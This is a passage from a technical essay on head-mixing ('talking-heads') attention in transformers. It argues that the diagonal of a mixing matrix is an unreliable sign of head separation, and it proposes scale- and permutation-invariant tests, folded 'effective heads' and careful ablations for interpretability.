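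Zhou and colleagues recommend folding T^V into each head's value matrix after training, which means replacing W_i with W_i T^V and discarding T^V. This removes the extra computation. It is also equivalent to setting T^V to the identity, which makes the diagonal perfect without changing what any head computes. In the linear version, the diagonal therefore reflects how the training code divides a head's value matrix into two factors, and a low diagonal is no evidence either way about whether heads exchange data.

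Two details make the plots hard to interpret, even as pictures of features. Zhou and colleagues clipped the plotted weights to between 0 and 1, so a diagonal entry of −2 would look the same as an entry of 0. They also trained with weight decay, which pulls weights toward zero. If it applied to T^V, it could have shrunk diagonal entries that started near 1 while the heads' value matrices grew to compensate.

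Zhou and colleagues do have a coherent sense of "interaction" in mind, in which heads influence one another's learning through the T^V they all share. In a table comparing methods, they label their own as "sharing" and talking-heads attention as "mixing". During training, errors in head 3's output change T^V, which changes head 5's values at the next step. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the shared weights stabilize training by constraining it, which would fit the smaller number of loss spikes. But a diagonal T^V is shared just as fully as a dense one, so a low diagonal doesn't measure this kind of interaction either. At most, it suggests that T^V moved a long way from its starting point.

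It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from sharing. In one set of experiments, Zhou and colleagues kept 32 query heads and varied the number of key-value heads that those heads share. The table gives the loss with and without the neural network version, which acts only on values. The reductions are taken from the paper and sometimes differ in the last digit from those calculated from the rounded losses.

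| Key-value heads | Ordinary | Knocking-heads | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.864 | 1.846 | 0.017 |
| 2 | 1.855 | 1.835 | 0.020 |
| 4 | 1.856 | 1.832 | 0.024 |
| 8 | 1.851 | 1.832 | 0.019 |
| 16 | 1.849 | 1.833 | 0.016 |
| 32 | 1.846 | 1.830 | 0.016 |

Zhou and colleagues emphasize that the benefit grows from one key-value head to four, which they attribute to more opportunities for sharing. But the model with one key-value head has no second value head to share the transformation with, and it still gets about 70 percent of the best reduction. The models with 16 and 32 value heads do no better. Most of the benefit therefore probably comes from the extra nonlinear step.

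### Head-mixing matrices in vision models

Vision transformers cut an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. *DeepViT* (Zhou, Kang and colleagues, 2021) found that in a 32-layer vision transformer, more than 90 percent of the attention patterns after the 17th layer closely resembled those of nearby layers, so the additional layers contributed little. The heads within each layer still differed from one another. *DeepViT* therefore added true head mixing, using a learned 12-by-12 matrix, Θ, to combine the heads' attention weights into new patterns after the softmax, followed by a normalization step. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image classification test, rose from 79.3 to 80.9 percent.

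Θ does the same job as P_w, and setting Θ to the identity would give ordinary attention except for the normalization. Zhou, Kang and colleagues show the learned Θ for the last layer only, and describe it as giving each new head a diverse set of weights over the old ones. This agrees with the BERT plots, but the paper does not report how Θ was initialized, so here too the diversity may be left over from a random initialization.

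The last layer may also be unrepresentative. In the paper's pictures of attention patterns, only the last layer's attention stayed nearly uniform after mixing was added. If all heads in a layer spread their attention almost evenly over the image, any weighted sum of their attention patterns is also almost even, and the normalization removes most of the remaining difference in scale. The training objective would then depend only weakly on the individual entries of Θ.

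Another experiment by Zhou, Kang and colleagues raises doubts about whether training finds the best mixing matrix. In a 16-layer model, they tried mixing in only the top layers, from the top 5 to the top 15. Accuracy was highest with five, the smallest number they tried. If training reliably found the best matrix, the extra matrices should have done little harm, because they could have stayed at or moved to the identity. The normalization step or overfitting might explain the loss of accuracy instead, but the result is still a reason not to assume that a layer with a dense Θ works better than the same layer with separate heads.

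*Going deeper with Image Transformers* (Touvron, Cord and colleagues, 2021) uses the original talking-heads design in CaiT, a family of image classifiers. Adding this design to a small vision transformer raised ImageNet accuracy from 79.9 to 80.3 percent. The paper includes no plots of the mixing matrices. Its pictures of individual heads can't show what heads look like after mixing, because they come from special final layers that gather information about the whole image, and the equations for those layers contain no mixing. Touvron and colleagues released their models, so other researchers could plot the matrices and compute their singular values without training anything.

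### Pairs of heads that start out separate

Golovneva, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Token Attention*, come closest to the experiment with an identity start. Their method has two parts. One combines the attention scores of neighboring tokens within each head, and the other mixes heads in fixed pairs. By default, the second part acts after the softmax. If A₁ and A₂ are the attention weights of the two heads in a pair, the new weights are

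A₁ⁿᵉʷ = w₁₁ A₁ + w₁₂ A₂  and  A₂ⁿᵉʷ = w₂₁ A₁ + w₂₂ A₂

The trained language model has about 880 million parameters, 24 layers and 16 heads per layer. Each layer mixes its heads in eight pairs, with four weights per pair, for a total of 768 head-mixing weights in the model. Written as a 16-by-16 matrix, the mixing in one layer has at most 32 nonzero entries out of 256. The design imposes this sparsity, so it doesn't show whether a model that could mix all 16 heads would learn to do so.

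Golovneva and colleagues describe two common patterns within the pairs. In the first, the 2-by-2 matrix is a multiple of the identity, so the two heads remain separate. They call the second "contrasting" because it subtracts one head's attention weights from the other's, as the Differential Transformer does by design.

They compared three starting points, and the identity gave the best final performance. Starting at zero or at a constant 0.3 changed perplexity by only 0.02 and 0.08, respectively, on an average of about 11.1. They published no head-mixing matrices from those other runs, so the matrices that ended near a multiple of the identity may have stayed close to where they began, as the dense BERT matrices may have.

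The contrasting pairs are better evidence because the mixing matrix starts as the identity, which has no negative entries, so training must have created the subtraction. They are the clearest published sign that a language model will learn to exchange information between heads when it starts with no exchange.

The exchange between heads also seems to matter for performance. The ordinary transformer had an average perplexity of 11.25. Golovneva and colleagues got 11.23 when they mixed neighboring tokens and normalized each head's output but did not mix heads. Mixing pairs of heads as well lowered it to 11.09, while repeated runs of the main models typically differed by 0.02 or less. Most of the improvement depended on the 768 weights that mix heads, many of them in matrices that left the two heads separate.

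## Does a diagonal or sparse matrix show which head carries which content?

A natural way to read a mixing matrix is as a table of connections between heads. *The Dual-Stream Transformer* (2026), which presents a language model designed for interpretability, includes a form of mixing with one number for each pair of heads and calls the resulting matrix an "interpretable head-to-head routing table" that one can plot directly. On this reading, a diagonal matrix means that every head keeps its own signal, and a sparse matrix lets a researcher trace the few exchanges between heads.

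Small examples show that the mixing matrix in talking-heads attention is an unreliable guide to which head carries which content. Its diagonal can be all zeros even when the heads exchange nothing, and a single layer's matrix can look almost diagonal or evenly mixed depending on an arbitrary choice of units.

### Head numbers are arbitrary

Take a layer with two heads of each kind and these mixing matrices:

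P_l = [[0, 1], [1, 0]]  and  P_w = [[1, 0], [0, 1]]

The diagonal entries of P_l are all zero. Softmax head 1 takes its scores from query-key head 2 alone and passes its weights to value head 1 alone, so no signals combine. If we swap the labels of the two query-key heads, along with their query and key matrices, P_l becomes the identity and the output stays the same, so this is ordinary two-head attention with the query-key heads relabeled.

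Renumbering the heads in any of the three sets doesn't change the function the layer computes. Renumbering the query-key heads reorders the rows of P_l, and renumbering the value heads reorders the columns of P_w. Renumbering the softmax heads reorders both the columns of P_l and the rows of P_w. Each set of twelve heads has about 479 million possible orderings.

When labels are random, the share of a matrix's total on the diagonal can't distinguish complete separation from complete mixing. A random reordering of twelve items leaves one in place on average, so a layer with no mixing has an average of one of its twelve nonzero entries on the diagonal, or 8.3 percent. A matrix with 144 equal entries, the most even mixing possible, also has 8.3 percent of its total on the diagonal.

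Sparsity survives renumbering the heads, because reordering rows and columns only moves the zeros. It is useful to check whether some numbering would make the matrix nearly diagonal, or at least split it into small blocks of heads that exchange signals only among themselves. For a layer with different numbers of query-key and softmax heads, such as the one with 6 and 24 that Shazeer and colleagues used, the equivalent of a diagonal matrix would be one in which each softmax head draws on a single query-key head.

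Some designs do fix the numbering. *The Dual-Stream Transformer* mixes vectors that are already cut into one block per head. If a layer adds its output to a running vector cut into the same blocks, block 3 is the same block before and after mixing, and a diagonal matrix keeps the blocks separate. Talking-heads attention doesn't fix the numbering this way, because every head can read from and write to the whole residual stream.

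### Entries have no common scale

Multiplying the query matrix of one query-key head by 10 makes all its scores ten times larger. Dividing that head's row of P_l by 10 then restores the original mixed scores, so the layer's output stays the same even though the entries of P_l have changed. The table shows the effect on a small matrix in which query-key head 1 feeds only softmax head 1, while query-key head 2 feeds both softmax heads equally.

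| Query matrix of head 2 | P_l | Share of total on the diagonal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | [[1, 0], [1, 1]] | 67% |
| Multiplied by 10 | [[1, 0], [0.1, 0.1]] | 92% |
| Divided by 10 | [[1, 0], [10, 10]] | 52% |

Softmax head 1, whose inputs are in the left column, seems to depend mainly on query-key head 1 in the second version and on query-key head 2 in the third, yet all three layers compute the same function. Scaling each matrix as a whole, as Shazeer and colleagues did for their plots, doesn't remove this ambiguity, because the arbitrary factor can differ from row to row. Value heads can be rescaled too. Multiplying a value matrix by any nonzero number and dividing the corresponding column of P_w by the same number leaves the layer's output unchanged, and if the number is negative, every sign in the column flips.

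The softmax heads have no such freedom. Doubling a column of P_l would sharpen that head's attention, and no later matrix could undo this in general. The weights that leave the softmax always sum to one, which fixes their scale too. We can therefore compare entries along a row of P_l to see which softmax heads use query-key head 3 the most. But we can't compare entries down a column to see which query-key head contributes most to softmax head 3, which is what someone trying to explain that head would want to know. For P_w, only comparisons down a column make sense.

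The ratios along a row of P_l are real properties of the layer, at least in the typical case. In T5 base, the query matrices of the twelve heads stack into one 768-by-768 matrix Q, and the key matrices stack into K. Both are normally invertible. The matrix that determines the scores of softmax head b is then

C_b = Qᵀ D_b K

where D_b is a diagonal matrix that contains each number P_l[a, b] 64 times, once for every entry of head a's keys. If C_1 is invertible, it follows that

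C_1⁻¹ C_2 = K⁻¹ (D_1⁻¹ D_2) K

The eigenvalues of this product are the ratios P_l[a, 2] / P_l[a, 1]. They depend only on the product, so the ratios can be recovered from the two scoring rules, C_1 and C_2, without knowing how the layer splits the rules into queries, keys and mixing weights. C_1 and C_2 do not determine the scale of each row.

Golovneva and colleagues found that when they trained models without normalizing each head's output, the head-mixing weights grew from layer to layer. They suggest that the heads' outputs had to be larger because the residual stream grows with depth. Larger output matrices could have had the same effect, so this growth is not evidence that heads exchange more in deeper layers. The pattern disappeared with normalization, which they attribute to normalization undoing the scaling. Their "identity with scaling" is then equivalent to the plain identity.

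### The starting point can decide the diagonal

TensorFlow's talking-heads code initializes P_l and P_w randomly by default, which lets us predict the average diagonal without knowing what the model learns.

Random initialization doesn't depend on how the heads are numbered, and neither do the loss or the usual training algorithms. Any trained matrix is therefore as likely as the same matrix with its rows or columns reordered. Averaged over random seeds, each of the 144 positions in a 12-by-12 matrix holds the same share of the total, so the 12 positions on the diagonal hold 8.3 percent, whether training produces heavy mixing or none.

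If the BERT matrices from section 3 started this way, their missing diagonal is therefore no evidence at all of exchange between heads.

Initializing at the identity matrix causes the opposite problem, because the diagonal holds 100 percent of the weight before training begins. The matrix may then stay mostly diagonal just because changing it would barely reduce the loss. The query and key feature matrices in *Knocking-Heads Attention*, which hardly affected the loss, may be an example.

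The best evidence would come from training the same model several times with different initial mixing matrices. If runs from both identity and random initializations ended with matrices that are sparse up to a renumbering of the heads, this would show that training favors sparsity. If each run ended close to where it began, the matrices would mostly reflect the initialization.

### Large entries can have little effect

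Suppose two softmax heads have nearly the same attention weights for three tokens, (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) and (0.58, 0.31, 0.11). Compare two versions of P_w:

[[1, 0], [0, 1]]  and  [[0.5, 0.5], [0.5, 0.5]]

With the identity matrix, each value head gets the weights of one softmax head. With the even matrix, both get the average of those weights, (0.59, 0.305, 0.105). Half of the matrix's total is now off the diagonal, but none of the value heads' weights has changed by more than 0.01.

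To see why, write w̄ for the average of the two patterns. The coefficients of value head c are

u_c = (P_w[1, c] + P_w[2, c]) w̄ + ½ (P_w[1, c] − P_w[2, c]) (w_1 − w_2)

If the patterns almost agree, w_1 − w_2 is close to zero, and the output depends mainly on the sum of the column. Training then does little to favor one division of that sum over another, so the matrix can stay as it was initialized, whether as the identity or as an even split.

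Subtraction is an important exception. With a column of (1, −1), the entries sum to zero and only the difference between the patterns remains, here (0.02, −0.01, −0.01). The off-diagonal entry removes almost everything that value head 1 would otherwise receive. When two heads are similar, an off-diagonal entry of a given size can therefore change what a value head receives very little or a great deal, depending on the signs. The contrasting pairs that Golovneva and colleagues found may work this way, so the similarity of the heads in a pair isn't a reason to dismiss them.

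How similar two heads look also depends on the text. Two induction heads in one layer would both attend mostly to the first token until something in the text repeated, so mixing them would change little before then.

A large entry in the pre-softmax mixing matrix P_l can have no effect. If a query-key head gives every token a score of 7, an entry of 3 adds 21 to every token's mixed score, and the softmax cancels any amount added equally to all tokens. An entry's effect also depends on how much the head's scores vary across tokens, which P_l doesn't show.

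### An entry is an amount, not a content

Even an entry of P_w that has a large effect does not show what content passes between two heads. Suppose softmax head 2 attends to the previous token and P_w[2, 1] = 0.5. Value head 1 then adds half of its own value for the previous token to its output. P_w is the same whether the OV circuit of value head 1 copies the previous word into the residual stream or writes whether that word was plural.

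P_l acts on match scores, and P_w acts on attention patterns, which specify the tokens to attend to. The content a head carries comes from its OV circuit, and its QK circuit explains why it attends to certain tokens. Even if P_l and P_w are perfectly diagonal, a researcher who wants to know what a head contributes has to examine the QK and OV matrices.

The mixing in *The Dual-Stream Transformer* is closer to a true routing table because it passes on the heads' vectors themselves. Entry i of head k's new vector is a weighted sum of entry i of every head's old vector, so a single weight scales everything one head passes to another. But if a head's vector carries both the topic of a sentence and the tense of its verb, the table doesn't give them separate weights.

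The paper also ranks this kind of mixing as more expressive than giving each head its own projection matrix with no exchange. That can't be right for a single step, because a projection matrix can swap two entries within one head's vector and a table of scalars cannot. A heads-by-heads matrix represents how information moves between heads, but not changes to what a head's information means.

### A better test

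A sounder test would have to be unaffected by numbering and scale, and would have to measure whether the exchange matters to the model.

A researcher should multiply each entry by the size of the signal it acts on. For P_l, they can run the model on ordinary text, measure how much the scores of query-key head a typically vary across the tokens available to one query, and multiply row a by that number. For P_w, the natural multiplier is the average length of the vector that value head c would write using the attention weights of softmax head b. Both products stay the same under the rescalings above, because enlarging the signal by some factor shrinks the entry by the same factor.

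One could instead use the weights alone and multiply each entry by the norm of the QK or OV circuit. This takes less compute, but a circuit may be large in directions that real text rarely uses. A related problem arises when researchers compare heads in different layers of ordinary transformers. Elhage and colleagues did this by multiplying two heads' circuits and dividing the norm of the product by the norms of the circuits. The division removes the overall scale, but directions that the circuits stretch strongly still dominate the result. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) proposes a measure that uses only the angles between the subspace one head writes to and the subspace another reads from, so stretching does not affect it.

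In a small two-layer model, their measure was high for exactly two pairs, each joining a previous-token head to the strongest induction head. The older score was high for only one of these pairs, and noisier elsewhere. In GPT-2 small, the two measures had rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.89 across all pairs of heads, but only −0.25 to 0.19 among pairs in the top 3 percent on either measure. Part of this drop is an artifact, because selecting pairs that are high on at least one measure lowers the correlation by itself. Still, how a measure treats scale clearly affects which connections look strongest. A measure for mixing matrices should not discard size completely, because the question is how much the heads exchange.

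**Matching.** The researcher then looks for the numbering that puts the most weight on the diagonal. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for one-to-one assignment, finds it almost instantly without trying all 479 million orderings. With the softmax heads held fixed, matching query-key heads to them through P_l and matching value heads to them through P_w are two separate problems.

A baseline of 8.3 percent is too low for judging the share of the total on the matched diagonal. It is right for an even matrix, or for a random matrix in a fixed numbering, but matching picks the best of many numberings, so some large entries will line up by chance. If entries are random and spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, those in the best matching average almost nine tenths of the maximum size, compared with half for the whole matrix, which gives a share of about 15 percent. For a real matrix, one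 can shuffle the weighted entries within each row many times, repeat the matching, and count how often the shuffled share is at least as large as the real one. Yamagiwa and colleagues similarly compare their overlaps with those of random subspaces.

Another useful measure is the effective number of inputs to a head. If m_1 to m_12 are the sizes of the head's weighted inputs, this number is commonly calculated as (Σ m)² / Σ m², which is 1 when there is a single input and 12 when all twelve are equal. This measure doesn't need a diagonal, so it also works for layers with different numbers of heads. The table applies these measures to five 12-by-12 matrices, assuming the entries are already weighted.

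| Matrix | Share on raw diagonal | Share after best matching | Effective inputs per head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Identity, randomly renumbered | 8.3% on average | 100% | 1 |
| All entries equal | 8.3% | 8.3% | 12 |
| Diagonal entries 5, all others 1 | 31% | 31% | 7.1 |
| Random, between −0.5 and 0.5 | 8.3% on average | about 15% | about 9 |

A plot of the fourth matrix would show a bright diagonal, but the eleven small entries in each row add up to more than twice the large one. By this measure, a head's own signal is a minority of what it receives. If the twelve signals vary independently, however, the squared entries better measure their contributions, and the diagonal accounts for 69 percent (25 out of 36). Both measures are valid, so a paper that calls a matrix diagonally dominant should state which one it used.

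The last step is to remove the unmatched entries and measure how much worse the model predicts held-out text. Setting them to zero would be misleading. In the example with two similar heads, zeroing the off-diagonal entries of the even matrix would halve every coefficient, and the loss might rise a lot even though the heads exchanged almost nothing of interest. Moving those entries onto the diagonal instead preserves each column's sum and changes the output very little. For P_l, one could rescale each softmax head's remaining scores so that they vary as much as before. Where heads subtract from each other, the fair replacement isn't obvious, so researchers should probably report results for several.

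The result also needs a control, such as removing randomly chosen entries with the same total weight. Training the model briefly after the removal would help show whether it needs the exchange between heads. If the loss recovers quickly, the model had come to rely on the exchange without needing it; if not, the exchange is probably doing something that separate heads can't easily replace. Mixing lowered the log-perplexity of the 12-head T5 model by 0.037, so an increase of 0.001 after removal would be negligible and one of 0.03 would be large.

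Nobody appears to have published such a test for a talking-heads model. Shazeer and colleagues inferred exchange between heads from the plots, without weighting the entries, matching the heads or removing anything. Golovneva and colleagues trained a model without head mixing, which measures how much the whole mechanism helps but not how much particular entries in a trained matrix contribute.

The test would take fairly little compute because trained models are available. Only the comparison of different starting points would require training a model from scratch. Google's list of *released checkpoints* for T5 includes two models with talking-heads attention, of about 250 million and 800 million parameters, though they are not officially supported. TensorFlow (2020) announced base and large versions of BERT with talking-heads attention. The CaiT image classifiers would extend the test beyond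 language, and Keras, a software library, has a worked example of that architecture.

### What a diagonal matrix would establish

Suppose P_l and P_w both passed, so that after matching and weighting they were close to diagonal and removing the off-diagonal entries barely hurt performance. Each softmax head would then have one query-key head and one value head to itself. The layer would closely approximate an ordinary attention layer, and researchers could use their existing methods for ordinary heads.

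If only P_l passed, each attention pattern would still come from a single QK circuit of the usual size, so one could study where each softmax head attends as usual. But each pattern could feed into all twelve OV circuits, so no single OV circuit would describe what the head writes.

A diagonal or sparse matrix would not make any head single-purpose. An ordinary transformer is the perfectly diagonal case, and the head from section 1 that completes two different phrases with "keep" comes from one.

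Heads can still be readable when the matrix is neither diagonal nor sparse. For example, query-key head 1 might match repeated words that begin with A to M, and query-key head 2 might do the same for N to Z. A softmax head that adds their scores would attend to earlier copies of the current word, whatever its first letter. Its column of P_l would have two equal entries, making the matrix look more mixed, but the combined rule is simpler to describe than either part.

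## What is left to inspect after dense mixing?

In that example, the sum of two scoring rules is easier to describe than either rule alone. Such sums can be computed for a whole trained layer by multiplying the mixing matrices into the surrounding weights. If the mixing is static, so that P_l and P_w are the same for every input, the result has the form of an ordinary attention layer. Dense mixing therefore still leaves separate heads to study, although they are larger than ordinary heads and share weights with each other.

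### Folding the matrices into the heads

Let A_a be the QK circuit of query-key head a, and B_c the OV circuit of value head c. For a query at position i, query-key head a gives position j the score x_iᵀ A_a x_j. Every head uses the same two vectors, so adding up the scores with the weights in P_l is the same as adding up the matrices:

L_b(j) = Σ_a P_l[a, b] x_iᵀ A_a x_j = x_iᵀ C_b x_j,  where C_b = Σ_a P_l[a, b] A_a

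On the output side, value head c contributes Σ_j u_c(j) B_c x_j. Its coefficients u_c(j) are sums over the softmax heads, Σ_b w_b(j) P_w[b, c]. Substituting these and summing over the value heads first gives

layer output at i = Σ_b Σ_j w_b(j) M_b x_j,  where M_b = Σ_c P_w[b, c] B_c

This is the formula for an ordinary layer in which head b has QK circuit C_b and OV circuit M_b. An effective head is a softmax head together with these two folded circuits.

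For the two-head example from section 2, folding gives

C_1 = A_1 + 0.5 A_2  and  M_1 = B_1 − 0.5 B_2
C_2 = 0.5 A_1 + A_2  and  M_2 = 0.5 B_1 + B_2

Effective head 1 puts two thirds of its attention on the first token. It writes what B_1 extracts from the tokens it attends to, minus half of what B_2 extracts. The value heads in this example had some negative coefficients, but the weights of an effective head are always positive and sum to one, so the minus sign now appears in M_1.

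Folding also removes the ambiguities of scale and numbering described in section 4. Rescaling or renumbering the query-key heads and value heads changes P_l and P_w but not C_b or M_b.

The two main sources for the previous sections each contain a version of this result. Shazeer and colleagues define a "general bilinear multihead attention", in which every head has two unrestricted matrices, one for scoring and one for output. Ordinary attention is the special case in which each matrix is a product of two smaller factors, and talking-heads attention is the case with three factors, the third being P_l or P_w. They also trained a 12-head T5 model with the unrestricted version, which reached a log-perplexity of 1.586, compared with 1.641 for talking-heads attention and 1.678 for ordinary attention. The unrestricted version used 14.2 million parameters per attention layer, compared with 2.4 million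 for ordinary attention, and each training step took about three times as long. Talking-heads attention gets 40 percent of the unrestricted version's improvement over ordinary attention with 288 extra parameters per layer.

Xiao and colleagues state the equivalence as two theorems about longer queries, keys and values. For the scores, they give each head a query that joins all the heads' queries end to end, each multiplied by its mixing weight, and a key that joins all the keys. The dot product of two joined vectors is the sum of the dot products of their pieces, so it equals the mixed score. For the attention weights, they join the values in the same way, let every head use the whole output matrix, and swap the order of the sums as above. (The second proof transposes the indices relative to the paper's definition of the mixing matrix, but this doesn't affect the result.) In T5 base, the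 joined vectors have 12 × 64 = 768 entries.

Static mixing therefore leaves every effective head separable, but it breaks the pairing between one query-key head and one value head. In an ordinary layer, the head that matches a verb with its subject also has its own OV circuit, so we can examine what it writes when it finds a match. In a layer with dense mixing, query-key head 3 influences where all twelve effective heads attend, and value head 3 influences what all twelve write.

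### Why the softmax fixes these units

The independence theorem from section 1 also makes effective heads identifiable. Tran and colleagues proved it in 2024 for scoring and output matrices of any rank, so it applies to C_b and M_b as well as to the narrower circuits of ordinary heads. If all the C_b differ and no M_b is zero, any other talking-heads layer that meets the same conditions and computes the same function has the same pairs of C_b and M_b, though possibly in a different order.

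One head's attention cannot be redistributed over other heads with different scoring rules, because softmax turns scores into exponentials, and a weighted sum of exp(J_1) and exp(J_2) cannot equal exp(J_1 + 0.5 J_2) for all scores. Tran and colleagues make this precise in their 2026 paper. If the heads' outputs cancel for every input, multiplying out the softmax denominators leaves a sum of polynomials times exponentials that is always zero, which forces every output matrix to be zero. Kim and Kim show that three-token texts are enough to tell the heads apart.

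The 2026 theorem also covers rotary position encoding, where C_b is a family of matrices, one for each distance between two tokens. Folding still works because P_l adds the heads' matrices separately at each distance, but a researcher has more matrices to examine per head.

The exception for heads with identical scoring rules also applies here. If two columns of P_l are equal, the two softmax heads count as a single effective head. Having more softmax heads than query-key heads doesn't force any of them to merge this way. In the T5 model with 6 query-key heads and 24 softmax heads, all the scoring rules are combinations of the same six matrices, but the layer still has 24 distinct effective heads as long as the columns of P_l differ.

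Linear attention, which some designs use to save computation, has no softmax and uses the scores directly as weights. Adding mixing matrices to such a layer gives

layer output at i = Σ_a Σ_c (P_l P_w)[a, c] Σ_j (x_iᵀ A_a x_j) B_c x_j

The two mixing matrices now affect the output only through their product, so we can replace P_l with P_l S and P_w with S⁻¹ P_w, for any invertible matrix S, without changing the output. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (Nguyen and Montúfar, 2026) describes the same freedom in a network that multiplies its input by two matrices in a row. In the paper's two-by-two example, S can vary in four independent directions, and with twelve heads it can vary in 144.

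Without a softmax, the two-head example would therefore have many equally good descriptions, including these:

| | Head 1 scores with | Head 1 writes with | Head 2 scores with | Head 2 writes with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As built | A_1 + 0.5 A_2 | B_1 − 0.5 B_2 | 0.5 A_1 + A_2 | 0.5 B_1 + B_2 |
| Mixing moved to the outputs | A_1 | 1.25 B_1 | A_2 | B_1 + 0.75 B_2 |
| Mixing moved to the scores | 1.25 A_1 + A_2 | B_1 | 0.75 A_2 | B_2 |

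All three rows describe the same linear layer. Someone studying only the first row might conclude that head 1 subtracts information, but the other two rows contain no subtraction. With a softmax, the rows would describe three different layers, and only the first would match the example.

The softmax also fixes the scale of the scoring and value matrices. In *Geometry of Lightning Self-Attention*, Henry, Marchetti and Kohn (2024) study attention without normalization and with one head per layer. In a single layer of this kind, multiplying the scoring matrix by any nonzero number and dividing the value matrix by the same number leaves the function unchanged. For almost all weights, this is the only way to change the matrices without changing the function. They proved that the softmax removes this freedom, so a single layer's function almost always determines both matrices.

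### From 64 dimensions to 768

An ordinary head in T5 base compares tokens using queries and keys with 64 entries each, so its QK circuit is a 768-by-768 matrix of rank at most 64 and responds to at most 64 independent directions of the residual stream on each side. C_b is a sum of twelve such matrices, so its rank can be as high as 768. If the twelve query matrices stack into an invertible matrix, and the key matrices do too, the rank of C_b is exactly 64 times the number of nonzero entries in column b of P_l. A dense column then gives full rank, even if some of its entries are small. The same holds for M_b and the rows of P_w.

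Mixing is useful partly because it adds rank. *Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models* (2020) shows that a head whose size is smaller than the number of tokens cannot produce arbitrary attention patterns. For BERT-large, which has vectors of 1,024 entries and mostly 128 tokens per text, the limit is eight heads, and performance got worse beyond eight. By the same criterion, T5 base could have only one head for its 512 input tokens. But its ordinary version kept improving up to 24 heads, so T5 evidently doesn't need arbitrary attention patterns to do well.

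The folded circuits are probably simpler than their exact rank suggests. Cordonnier and colleagues found that about a third of the 768 dimensions captured nearly all the variation in BERT's combined query-key product (section 2). This product is the sum of the twelve QK circuits, which is the C_b produced by a column of ones in P_l. On that evidence, an effective head might use about 256 dimensions, four times as many as a single head has but far fewer than 768.

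However, this BERT model had no mixing matrices, and training with mixing could have produced circuits that overlap less. Xiao and colleagues applied the same analysis to a 6.9-billion-parameter model whose mixing depends on the input. They found that its QK circuits were considerably more diverse than those of an ordinary model of the same size, and its OV circuits moderately more so. For a model with static mixing, one could answer the question directly by computing the singular values of C_b and M_b, which requires only the weights.

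High rank has different consequences for the two circuits. If a layer mixes only the attention weights, an ordinary layer with up to 144 heads, one for each pair of a softmax head and a value head, could compute the same function. Head (b, c) would have the QK circuit A_b and the OV circuit P_w[b, c] B_c, and the twelve heads that share A_b would add up to one effective head with the OV circuit M_b. A researcher could split a high-rank M_b into OV circuits of ordinary rank, though different splits give the same function.

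This doesn't work for P_l. If C_b has rank 768, no number of ordinary heads with 64-entry keys can reproduce that effective head. Their scoring rules would all differ from C_b, so by the independence theorem M_b would have to be zero. Mixing the scores therefore creates attention patterns that we can't explain as several ordinary heads working in parallel.

### Two attention maps and three ablations

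Researchers often begin by plotting a head's attention map, a heat map of how strongly it attends to each token. A talking-heads layer has two candidates for "the attention map of head 3". One shows the softmax weights w_3 before P_w, and the other shows the coefficients u_3 after it. Each belongs to its own way of writing the layer's output as an exact sum:

layer output at i = Σ_b Σ_j w_b(j) M_b x_j = Σ_c Σ_j u_c(j) B_c x_j

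The first sum has one term per effective head, each with a proper attention pattern and a high-rank OV circuit. The second has one term per value head. It keeps the OV circuits at rank 64, but its coefficients can be negative and no single QK circuit produces them. Both sums are correct, but it is easy to combine w_3 with B_3 by mistake because they have the same number. Their product is generally not a term in either sum.

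The distinction matters most for ablation, in which a researcher removes a component and measures the effect. "Ablating head 1" can mean three different experiments on the two-head example. The table gives the coefficients on the three tokens after each experiment.

| Set to zero | Coefficients, value head 1 | Coefficients, value head 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.788, 0.577, 0.135 | −0.088, 0.543, 0.045 |
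| Scores of query-key head 1 | 0.265, 0.970, 0.265 | 0.001, 0.499, 0.001 |
| Weights of softmax head 1 | 0.122, 0.333, 0.045 | 0.245, 0.665, 0.090 |
| Values of value head 1 | No output | −0.088, 0.543, 0.045 |

Removing the scores of query-key head 1 leaves nothing in the layer to distinguish the first token from the third, and both value heads concentrate on the second. Removing softmax head 1 changes value head 2 from subtracting a little of the first token's value to adding a quarter of it. Removing value head 1 leaves value head 2 unchanged.

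In an ordinary layer, zeroing a head's attention weights has the same effect as zeroing its values, because both delete one term from the layer's sum. Zeroing its scores makes that head attend evenly to all tokens and leaves the other heads unchanged. With dense mixing, these three ablations have different effects, and only removing a softmax head deletes exactly one effective head. Removing a query-key head changes every effective head's attention through the softmax, so the effect of removing two query-key heads generally isn't the sum of their separate effects, even within the layer. A paper that reports an ablation in a talking-heads model should therefore state whether its head numbers refer to query-key, softmax or value heads.

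High rank also makes it harder to recover one head's contribution from the layer's output. *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (2026) proves that no later linear map can recover a particular head's contribution from the sum alone. This needs qualifying for an ordinary layer such as T5 base's, where the output matrix W_O is square and normally invertible, so someone who knows W_O can undo it and read off all twelve heads' averaged values. The paper allows for this, explaining that the problem it addresses is how to assign recovered components to heads, not whether the output map has an inverse.

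If M_2 has full rank, any linear map that removes every possible contribution of effective head 2 maps everything to zero, including the contribution of effective head 1. Later layers therefore can't use a linear map to pick out one effective head.

### Can anyone read a full-rank head?

Isolating a 768-by-768 matrix may still be little help in understanding it. Even ordinary heads are only partly readable. *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) calls the OV circuit the opaque half of a head. One can plot where a head attends, but the value it carries is a dense vector, and nothing in training makes its entries correspond to anything a person could name. The attention map of an effective head is just as easy to plot, but its OV circuit blends up to twelve circuits that were already hard to read.

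The objection has some force, because rank limits how much a circuit can do. Henry and colleagues use a standard formula to count the free parameters in a matrix of limited rank, which gives 94,208 for a 768-by-768 matrix of rank 64. An unrestricted matrix of the same size has 589,824. A full-rank circuit therefore has about six times as many free parameters, and could use them for many unrelated jobs.

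But high rank doesn't by itself make a circuit hard to describe. The identity matrix has full rank, and an OV circuit equal to it simply copies the attended token's vector. Nor does low rank guarantee an easy description, since a rank-one matrix can respond to a direction that matches no named concept. The twelve effective heads of a layer also can't vary freely, because they all combine the same twelve QK circuits and twelve OV circuits. If those circuits have clear functions, one can explain an effective head by listing its main components and their weights. If they don't, the list won't help, and the combined circuit would need to be simpler than its components for the head to be explained.

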